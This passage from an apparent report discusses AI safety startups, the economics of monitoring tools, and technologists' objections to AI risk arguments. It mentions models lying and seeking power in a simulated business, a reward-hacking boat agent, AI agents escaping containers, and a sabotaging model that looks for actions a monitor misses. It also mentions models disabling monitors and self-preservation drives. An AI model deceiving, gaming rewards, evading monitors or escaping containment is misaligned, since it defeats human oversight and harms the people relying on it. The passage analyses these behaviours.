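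He told technical people tempted by a job at a big AI lab to start a company instead. He thought they would have more fun and a much larger counterfactual effect, since a lab would probably fill the job anyway. Because he had struggled to hire people who build products, he believed the AI safety community had far fewer of them than researchers and philosophers.

Petersson acknowledged that he could not easily follow Y Combinator's standard advice to launch early and find out whether people wanted the product, because most of the dangers he cared about lay in the future. There were also few buyers, and many were academics without much money. His own customers were mostly researchers, while others in the field sold to governments. Y Combinator tells founders that a hundred passionate users are better than a million indifferent ones, but he pointed out that this assumes the hundred will eventually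 grow into many more. His main remedy was to charge more, because a customer with no alternative supplier would probably haggle before walking away.

Charging more helps with revenue but leaves the company dependent on very few buyers. If a firm tests models for three AI labs and loses one of them after an unflattering report, it may lose a third of its income. Its staff would have good reason to word the next report gently. Petersson did not discuss this risk, and he said that liking his customers was one of the pleasures of the job.

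His prediction that people would pay once they felt the problem has held up well. By 2026 businesses were giving AI agents access to their systems, and a market for securing those agents had appeared among ordinary companies. RegTech Analyst's *LocalGlobe backs $13m raise for agentic security firm Trent AI* cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three in four companies planned to use AI agents within two years, while only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Trent AI raised the $13 million in April to sell security for such agents. In October, Asymptote Labs raised $5.5 million for tools that record and block risky actions by coding agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*).

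### Programs that look for founders

Several organizations now recruit people to start safety companies and help them through the first months. Seldon Lab in San Francisco, founded by Finn Metz and Esben Kran, is among the most commercial, investing in startups and expecting a return. Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety* announced a small, invitation-only pilot in 2025. For the second group, Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* advertised up to $500,000 per startup for five to ten teams, plus three months of office space and introductions to customers. Seldon wanted highly technical founders, especially people who had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. The topics ranged from controls on computing power to insurance against harm from AI.

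The pilot included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. In its appeal for further funding, Seldon Lab reported that the pilot companies had together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI. Six teams completed the second program, and Seldon Lab held a pitch day for them on April 16, 2026. Their products included automated defense against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and new ways to control AI systems.

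Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who works on AI safety, asked what difference Seldon had made to the first group. The question is reasonable because Andon Labs had existed since 2023 and had already been through Y Combinator. Kran replied that Seldon had brought the companies at least $565,000 of direct investment they would not otherwise have received. That is less than 6 percent of the $10 million. He also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round, which he said the company had confirmed, and with blocking a predatory investor who "may have had a 40% chance" of destroying one company's mission within two years. Seldon also helped companies re-register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

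Some of this is probably true, but the 40 percent is Kran's guess about a hypothetical. He conceded that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategic direction, because the founders had strong opinions. They had evidently decided to work on safety before they arrived, so Seldon's first group shows more about helping committed people than about persuading new ones.

Catalyze Impact, an incubator with a base in London, supports founders at an earlier stage. Many of its participants have no organization yet, and some have no co-founder. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* planned a first three-month program for early 2024, on the grounds that existing research organizations were not growing fast enough to take in the available talent. In its *AI Safety Incubation Program*, applicants could expect to test how well they worked with possible co-founders, meet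 mentors and request a stipend. The funding is also smaller and mostly charitable. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* shows donors three to six proposals at a time, and considers $50,000 to $300,000 enough to launch a nonprofit.

Catalyze's organizations include Lyra Research, which uses existing models to automate safety research, and More Light, which helps insiders at AI labs who have evidence of wrongdoing. Protecting whistleblowers is unlikely to make investors much money, so a purely commercial program would probably have passed over More Light. Another, Luthien, builds on research into AI control, meaning methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Luthien pitched at Seldon's event in April 2026, having moved from a mostly charitable program to a commercial one within a couple of years.

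Founders can also approach sympathetic investors directly. The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* invests $100,000 in each of its startups, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, offers them weekly advice. The fund uses a standard contract called a SAFE, under which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells some. The contract caps the company value used to calculate the fund's shares at $10 million, so the fund gets about 1 percent of the company even if later investors value it at $50 million.

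A program can also define safety so broadly that much of what it produces has little to do with AI risk. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, has a track for "defensive" technology. One guide for would-be safety founders warned that the track might produce some companies that reduce extinction risk, but also companies that make autonomous weapons or medical diagnosis software. Diagnostic software may be useful, but it does not help keep a superintelligent system under control.

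### Where investors' rewards can lead

Among the most likely ways its program could fail, Seldon listed the risk that a company might start by working on a serious safety problem and gradually drift toward whatever customers buy. Seldon thought its backers would then still have several competent teams making tools related to AI security, but with less effect on catastrophic risk.

Founders face pressure to drift from their mission because they need investors' approval to survive. AE Studio proposed finding investors who understand the danger and can wait years for a result. It expected fake safety work to spread through nonprofits and regulators as well as companies, and thought serious people could compete with it only by taking part. Someone who had watched several mission-driven companies fail was more doubtful, and said their founders had put off working out a business plan and had personal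 goals that clashed with what they owed their investors. The same person recommended registering as a public benefit corporation from the start. This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but the company will still lack revenue if customers don't want the safer product.

Petersson summed up the founder's dilemma in a formula:

Impact = Magnitude × Direction

Magnitude is how much a company changes the world, and direction is whether the change is good or bad. He thought many people who care about safety choose small projects that are certain to be good, and that they should accept more risk in exchange for scale. Suppose a small project is sure to do 1 unit of good, while a large company has a probability *p* of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does 100 units of harm. The large company's expected impact is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, so it is the better choice whenever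 *p* is above 50.5 percent.

The formula therefore favors growth for anyone who puts their own *p* even slightly above 50 percent. But founders are poor judges of their own *p*, and Petersson noted that growth tends to lower it, since a fast-growing company hires people who don't share its mission and gives votes to investors who want profit. If growth lowers a founder's *p* from 60 percent to 45 percent, the expected impact goes from 20 units of good to 10 units of harm. Petersson suspected that the people who have done the most good had aimed for scale, but a reader of the forum version replied that this was probably even more true of the people who have done the most harm.

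Another reader thought Petersson had described the choice badly. This reader argued that founders rarely get to trade a little safety for a little profit, and that those who do are "often just screwed" because they will choose profit each time. In this reader's view, the important decision is which company to start. Founders should look for a product whose safety value and commercial value are the same thing, and should take constant agonizing over the balance as a sign that they chose the wrong product.

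According to AI Engineer, Andon Labs began in 2023 as Vectorview. Its first idea failed, and within three weeks it was earning money from safety tests of AI models. It later became known for putting models in charge of businesses, beginning with a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* carries the slogan "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and says the company is building organizations that run without human supervision.

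Andon's best-known experiment is a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon gave Luna a corporate card, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and took no serious action as one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon's staff had to tell Luna to look up its own rules before it recommended dismissal, then reviewed and carried out the decision themselves. Andon is also the employees' legal employer, so that no one's livelihood depends solely on an AI's judgment. By September the shop had about $60,000 left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That month Andon also opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously.

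Andon said it was releasing Pion to learn from many more real businesses than it could run itself. Its tests have produced information that safety researchers want. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* describes a simulated business competition in which some of Anthropic's Opus models lied and sought power, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone. But people who sign up for Pion presumably want a business that runs itself, and Andon will be under pressure to make that work well. The company hasn't abandoned safety, yet one of its products now gives AI agents more control over money and staff.

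Tests of AI agents can serve both safety research and commercial development. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. An AI lab can use the benchmark to discover dangerous behavior, or as a target when training agents to make more money.

### What a monitoring tool makes safer

Monitoring is an easier product to assess. Suppose the bank's coding agents take 100,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful, such as deleting records or exposing a password. The bank buys a tool that blocks 90 percent of harmful actions, so one a month gets through.

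The bank now trusts its agents more and gives them five times as much work. They attempt 50 harmful actions a month and five get through, half as many as before the bank bought the tool. If the bank gives them ten times as much work, ten get through, the same number as before the tool. In general, a tool that blocks a share *c* of harmful actions reduces the number that get through only if use grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *c*). A tool that blocks half of them would lose its benefit once use doubled.

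This is the objection that safety products speed up AI deployment. Its strength depends on how much the bank would have expanded anyway. If competition would have forced the bank to give agents five times as much work even without the tool, the tool prevents 45 harmful actions a month and causes none. *Meet our Winter ’26 Accelerator Cohort* (Grife, 2026) introduces startups whose products are supposed to let regulated industries adopt AI without breaking the rules. Faster adoption is much of what such customers are paying for.

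AE Studio accepted that safety startups might speed up AI a little, but considered the effect negligible beside the enormous sums already being spent on making AI more capable. In its survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. One of the people behind the proposal guessed that voluntary restraint slows AI progress by at most 5 percent while probably halving progress on safety. If so, restraint would stretch ten years of AI development to about ten and a half, but only a little over five years' worth of safety work would get done in that time. Restraint looks like a terrible trade if the guess is right, but no measurement supports either number. The guess is also about safety research as a whole, so it isn't evidence that a particular monitoring tool is worth building.

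The bank's tool would do much less against the danger that advocates fear most, which is deliberate sabotage by a model trying to avoid detection. Unlike an agent that deletes records by mistake, such a model would look for the one harmful action in ten that the tool misses, and could then use the same method at every company with the same tool. A 90 percent success rate against accidents is therefore poor evidence of how well the tool would stop sabotage. The tool also does nothing about a more capable model inside an AI lab that has not installed it.

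Monitoring could still help indirectly. Records from thousands of companies might show a model repeatedly trying to disable its monitors, which regulators would find harder to dismiss than a thought experiment. Engineers who build monitoring tools for banks could later build them for AI labs. Luthien tries to address the harder case directly by designing for models that may be working against their users. Such a product is much more clearly relevant to extinction risk than one that only catches mistakes, though customers who worry mainly about mistakes may not pay extra for it.

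### When the pitch leaves out catastrophe

A founder can sell nearly all of these products without mentioning extinction. SafeWorld, which tests robots in simulation for large companies, announced $12.2 million in funding on October 5, 2026. Adding the funding for Trent AI and Asymptote Labs brings the total to $30.7 million for three companies that sell protection against everyday failures, about three times what Seldon reported for its whole first group. Investors clearly don't need to accept the argument about superintelligence to fund something called AI safety.

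This helps recruitment but makes the approach weak as outreach. An engineer who joins a robot-testing company will learn that machines can hurt people and that careful testing prevents it, but may never hear why a capable system would resist being switched off. The engineer may also conclude that AI safety is going well because the robots pass their tests. Karnofsky's worry about half-informed listeners applies here too.

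Commercial work might still prepare people for the fuller argument about AI risk, as MIRI hoped the Sequences would. Someone who has spent two years watching AI agents find ways around their restrictions needs less background explained than most programmers do. But somebody still has to make that argument, and a sales team has little reason to tell a customer that its product might fail against the AI systems of 2030.

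Andreessen Horowitz's Speedrun program helped lead the investment in SafeWorld. The firm is also a major funder of Leading the Future's campaign against AI regulation. These positions are consistent, because an investor can expect to profit from safety tests that customers choose to buy and still oppose a law that requires them.

### Founders at San Francisco Tech Week

AE Studio had hoped that safety companies would make regulation easier to pass. It thought the industry would fight harder against oversight if most of its investors ignored the risk of extinction, and that investors who took the risk seriously could weaken this opposition.

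In October 2026, about a month after Coxon's resignation, technology founders showed little sign of such a change. In late September, President Trump hosted AI executives for the signing of a 308-word voluntary safety agreement, under which the most advanced labs would follow safety protocols and monitor themselves. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes founders and investors at San Francisco Tech Week in October as elated by the government's refusal to regulate. Safety was "not top of mind" at one crowded event, where they said the hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defense and security. A speaker there pointed to a $1 trillion defense budget, including $13.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems.

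The reporter was not surveying founders, and an event about investing in defense attracts people who want to hear about government money. Andreessen Horowitz had also organized the wider series of events. The founders in Seldon's program, for example, might have answered quite differently. But Mok (2026), in *The Tech Bros and the Pols*, had a similar impression at a Politico conference in San Francisco on December 1. The politicians there said almost the same things about regulation, and Mok took the disappointing turnout as a sign that most local technology people still didn't think it important.

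The industry's dislike of rules has limits. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. They wanted predictable rules, which help any business plan for the long term. A company that sells safety tests has an even stronger reason to want regulation, because a law requiring tests would bring it customers. The founders of such companies could become valuable allies in a campaign for mandatory testing. They would have much less to gain from the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, since their business needs a steady supply of new models.

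David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, objected to the voluntary agreement that week. He called it "no substitute for hard law" and said that new generations of models were arriving only weeks apart. Robinson came to this view after working on AI safety, and selling safety products may lead some founders to it too. But they can sell those products without reaching the same conclusion, and many of those at Tech Week expected to do very well without any law.

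## Why many technologists reject the message

Many founders at San Francisco Tech Week paid little attention to AI risk. Other technologists have heard the argument, sometimes at length, and think it is wrong. They object for different reasons, so a reply that works on one person can backfire on another. A warning from the head of an AI company may impress someone who thought the danger was science fiction, but it will look like advertising to someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products.

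### A talk to web developers

In October 2016 the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski told a web developers' conference in Zagreb that superintelligence was "The Idea That Eats Smart People." The talk was still circulating as an answer to concerns about AI risk almost ten years later, for example in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the published text of the talk, Cegłowski first restates Bostrom's argument as six premises: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds very different from ours are possible, computers can still become much smaller and faster, an electronic mind would work at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. If all six are true, an AI could redesign itself repeatedly and far surpass people within days.

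Cegłowski's first complaint was that nobody can define general intelligence except by pointing to humans. He said people use the term for reasoning, language, prediction and skill at designing AI, then treat it as a single quantity, like the speed of a processor. He added that we don't know whether anyone can increase it without limit, and that a much smarter being might be crippled by despair.

He also doubted that intelligence gives much power over others. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would likewise have to persuade people to do things. He gave the further example of Australian soldiers with machine guns, who failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s.

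He also did not accept that a brilliant machine could have a simple goal. He thought complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine built to make paper clips might spend its time writing poems about them. He said the smartest person he had ever met, a former roommate, mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

He gave several reasons to expect an AI to develop slowly. He argued that intelligent animals need long childhoods and that an AI would have to learn from people at a human pace. He also argued that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a chip because their skill depends on the civilization around them.

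He then asked his listeners to set the arguments aside and look at the people making them. If visitors in strange robes gave you an irrefutable case that a UFO was coming, he said, you would be right to send them away. To him, belief in superintelligence seemed like a religion for atheists, with a godlike being, immortality, great urgency and requests for money. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers," meaning it was fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time.

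This last approach is especially hard for advocates to answer, because a listener who adopts it treats persuasiveness as a warning sign, so a better argument will not help. It is also a sensible defense for someone who is very easily persuaded, as Cegłowski says he is. But the result depends on which comparison the listener chooses. Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the methods behind current AI, and most people would not treat scientists who warn about their own field the way they would treat visitors in robes.

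Cegłowski also objected that people worried about superintelligence had the wrong priorities. He compared them to atomic scientists so worried about setting the atmosphere on fire that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. He thought the urgent problems were surveillance and the ways people could use AI to exploit one another. Someone can agree with this and still think superintelligence is possible.

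### How the talk has aged

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the complaint about definitions, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and generate text, and Bender, a linguist, considers grouping them together part of the marketing. She is right that progress in one of these is little evidence of progress in the others. But the argument about risk doesn't need the term. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, and anyone can ask how well a particular system plans, writes software or deceives people. The objection works better against loose forecasts than against worries about a specific system.

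"Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a 2016 talk, argues that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. Its examples are that Stephen Hawking couldn't get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers failed to wipe out emus in the 1930s. The Hawking example is weaker now that companies give AI agents passwords, money and access to the internet. The break-outs of 2026 showed that these agents can do a great deal without persuading anybody. The emus did survive the soldiers, but people still decide how much of Australia is farmland.

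The argument from childhood was doubtful even in 2016. Earlier that year, the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) attributes the win to computing power, which had let AlphaGo play for the equivalent of thousands of years. The argument still has some force outside games and software, because an AI that must wait for laboratory results or human reactions will learn slowly.

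Cegłowski was largely right about how AI would advance. He said the successes came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that the trained networks are hard to understand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the same process, with more emphasis on computing power, as his reason for being afraid. Cegłowski inferred that an AI would find nothing inside itself to adjust, but AI can speed up AI development without adjusting itself. By October 2025, Clark wrote, AI tools were contributing substantial code to the systems that would train their successors, though this was not yet "self-improving AI."

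The question of motives is less settled. Customers don't want an agent like Cegłowski's roommate, so companies train agents to persist. In December 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, published a video of an AI steering a boat in a racing game. The boat drove in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race, because running over the same target kept raising the AI's score. Cegłowski could still be right about complex minds, since a game-playing program isn't one, but the example shows that developers can produce single-minded behavior they never wanted.

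One of Cegłowski's jokes also supports the case for worrying about AI risk. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he said, so nobody should expect engineers to write down ethics for a machine that keeps redesigning itself. MIRI would agree. Cegłowski could find this reassuring only because he doubted that anyone would build such a machine.

Some skeptics have changed their position as the evidence changed. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, still objects to scenarios borrowed from science fiction because they frighten people without suggesting realistic policies. But he accepts that AI systems can break out of their containers and says this is already happening.

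Others now base their doubts on the limits of language models. A safety researcher commenting on *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, shared those doubts and did not expect superintelligence within five years, but strongly disagreed that this was a reason to stop discussing it. Another comment was that researchers would look for a different method if language models stopped improving.

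### Delay as a cost in lives

Marc Andreessen thinks the danger lies in caution. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He thinks AI could help with almost every other problem, and that slowing it down would kill people it could have saved from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He calls such deaths "a form of murder." As a precedent, he cites nuclear power, which he says excessive precaution kept from spreading. He considers this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

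Andreessen endorses accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately pushing technological development forward. He drew on effective accelerationism, or "e/acc," a movement that began among technology users on Twitter. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, its founders thought the technology world had become a monoculture and feared it would become paralyzed. Andreessen put two of the movement's accounts at the top of his list of "patron saints." His firm was still promoting the manifesto in January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast discussion of it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) said he often voices what other technologists and investors think.

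Andreessen is right that delay can have victims, and advocates of a pause should count them. Say AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a one-year halt would postpone all of this benefit. The halt would then cost 10 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than:

10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points

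If AI could prevent 60 million deaths a year, roughly all deaths worldwide, the threshold would still be only 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower it, and so would a narrower halt that stopped companies from training larger models but let hospitals keep using existing ones. However, a halt that only let less careful developers catch up would lead to more deaths without reducing the risk from AI.

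The dispute depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and whether a pause would make it safer. Andreessen's manifesto offers little on either question. It says people will always be the masters of technology, and it lists "existential risk," along with sustainability and tech ethics, among the names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign." A writer at 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since most of his critics like technology too.

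Many engineers probably also like the manifesto because it tells them that building is one of the most virtuous things a person can do, while advocates of caution ask them to feel uneasy about their jobs.

### Warnings as a business strategy

Clark's essay, which began as a speech at a Berkeley conference, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and finds, when the light goes on, that they are real creatures. He said he was optimistic about what the technology could do but also "deeply afraid." He wanted people in AI to spend less time persuading the public of particular dangers and more time listening. He also urged the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

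David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on October 14, 2025. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

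Regulatory capture means companies get rules written for their own benefit. A required safety audit costing $2 million would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could put a startup with $5 million in the bank out of business. A large lab might support such a rule because it wants safety, fewer competitors, or both. The charge of regulatory capture is much weaker against rules that exempt small companies.

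If accelerationists dismiss the talk of danger as only a commercial tactic, they don't have to answer it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for them.

The suspicion returned in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, asked what the executives had to gain and pointed to the midterm elections, planned stock market listings and a chance to shape their own safety rules. Coxon had called for a pause, but the companies used the attention to present themselves as cautious leaders. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention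 away from present dangers such as military AI, which was already being used to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Most technology leaders have played down warnings of extinction from AI, which they would have little reason to do if the warnings were simply good for business. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. As of late 2024, Elon Musk was the only current head of one of the largest technology companies who had explicitly called AI an extinction risk. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed a California safety bill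 that year.

This record is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry invented the danger. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because a company that sells advanced models and wants a reputation for handling them safely has different interests from one that sells chips or advertising.

Sam Altman's statements don't fit either theory well. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he wrote in 2024 about the future of AI didn't mention extinction. In September 2026 he was warning people again. If frightening people were the best way to raise money, he would have had little reason to stop while OpenAI was growing so fast. But someone who says whatever suits the moment could also have made these statements.

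People's motives for warning about AI are not evidence of whether the warnings are true. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to make his warnings, and MIRI wants a halt that would ruin the AI companies' plans. Such people are probably much better messengers than an AI company's chief executive for an audience that suspects a sales pitch.

### Institutions as the brake

Some technologists accept that AI will change the world but reject the advocates' account of how. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They called AI "normal" to object to the habit of treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent, not to suggest that it was unimportant.

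Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart the main positions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. The researchers think some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI itself. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing professions and rules as they are.

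In medicine, for example, executives predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease, and skeptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors think the skeptics are right about the trials but should also ask how to make testing faster without making it unsafe.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see progress on open-ended tasks falling further behind the rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Anyone who forecasts from checkable tasks could therefore expect AI to do research without people much sooner than it will. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

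They would address risk with a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Clark describes a study in which researchers from Microsoft and other organizations used AI to design 76,080 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed some of them. Updates improved the software, but no updated program caught every variant that seemed likely to work. Better screening would help whether the order came from a terrorist or an AI system.

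Advocates of a halt can fairly object that institutions mainly slow down those who obey them. A drug company has to wait for a trial, but an AI system that steals passwords can act without approval. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, attributes that essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking. That may be so, but it does not rebut the essay, just as accusing Anthropic of self-interest did not rebut its claims. The disagreement is about how much an AI system could do before laboratories, banks and armies that people still controlled got in its way. Many programmers have watched a company take three years to replace its payroll software, so they will not find it strange to think that AI will change things slowly.

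### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is one of the few attempts to check whether skeptics simply haven't heard the argument properly, as advocates often hope. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning. Most had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and the rest included doctoral students, some personal contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Of the 111 who took part (about 10 percent), roughly two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Because the survey covered AI specialists, it provides little direct evidence about programmers or founders in general.

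Field found two clusters of beliefs among participants. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
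|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-surpassing AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

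The last figure, 77 percent (78 percent in the paper's summary), is weaker support for advocates than it seems, because people can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and still think the risks are overstated. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth of respondents held both views if the same people answered both questions.

Many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety terms. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. (The summary mistakenly gives this as the share who had "heard of" it.) Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight," which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.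 Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. People who are already worried about AI read about it and learn the terms, so worry may produce the familiarity. Including safety researchers in the sample also makes the pattern look stronger. For example, if 25 participants knew "scalable oversight" and four of them trusted the off switch, that would be 16 percent. Excluding eight safety researchers who didn't trust it would raise the figure to four in 17, or 24 percent. Knowing "instrumental convergence" was also only weakly linked to rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

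People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's participants expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, though far fewer knew the technical term for the reasoning behind it. Learning a term also doesn't necessarily make people accept the theory it comes from. Most doctors who reject homeopathy could not define "succussion," the vigorous shaking of a diluted remedy, and learning the definition would not change their minds. Cegłowski thought the concern about AI risk was silly, though he was better informed than most of Field's participants. He had read Bostrom, explained the orthogonality thesis to his audience and quoted Yudkowsky on "coherent extrapolated volition," a term that 77 percent of the participants didn't know or knew only by name.

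Field also tested whether a short reading would raise concern about AI risk. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people split among four texts and less than five minutes of reading, the test could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that one good short text would persuade most skeptics.

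Their written comments also suggest real disagreement. One participant dismissed arguments from rising computing power on the grounds that trends are not a guide to the future. Another, like Cegłowski, thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations. Ignorance probably explains some of the rejection, especially among people who know the argument only from films, but explaining the terminology would not answer these objections.

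### Raising the subject at work

A technologist who is persuaded may still have good reason to keep quiet, because an employee who brings up extinction at work risks sounding crazy. Critics call worried people "doomers" or "decels," short for decelerationists, and the writer at 404 Media expected to be called a decel just for criticizing Andreessen. Cegłowski told an audience of developers that the self-described rationalists were the craziest people in their industry.

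Raising the subject can also seem disloyal. Saying that advanced AI might kill everyone implies that colleagues who build it are doing something terrible and that the company's shares are overvalued. Employers have their own worries. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping Musk would tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. An ordinary employee has far less freedom than Musk to ignore such a request. Employees at startups funded by Andreessen's firm who have read his manifesto know that he counts "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas.

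This kind of silence can sustain itself. If three of the eight programmers on a team are worried and each assumes the others would laugh, none of them speaks, and their silence seems to confirm the assumption. Clark noticed relatively little talk of how people felt about the future of AI even at the Berkeley conference, where they had spent a weekend discussing it. Butterick noted that after Coxon resigned, workers at an AI company posted gloomy messages of their own. They may have held these views for some time and found them easier to express after someone else had spoken.

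These are anecdotes, mostly about famous people or AI companies, and a quiet team at a payments company may just not be interested. But they give an advocate reason to distrust how an audience reacts after a talk, since people who joke may be hiding concern and people who nod politely may be hiding contempt. A short anonymous questionnaire, given out before the talk and again a few months later, would be a much better guide to what they think.

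## Whether hearing the argument changes technical people's minds

Advocates who talk to engineers and researchers disagree about how to begin. Some start by describing the failures of present AI systems in technical language and bring up extinction late or only if someone asks. Others say early on that AI might kill everyone, because they believe it and think a softer version misleads people. Both groups rely mainly on their own conversations as evidence. A few researchers have measured people's views before and after hearing the argument, but mostly among machine-learning researchers or the general public.

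### Starting with failures that engineers know

Marius Hobbhahn makes a detailed case for adapting the message in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, and had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. His count includes talks, long conversations and brief chats beside a poster.

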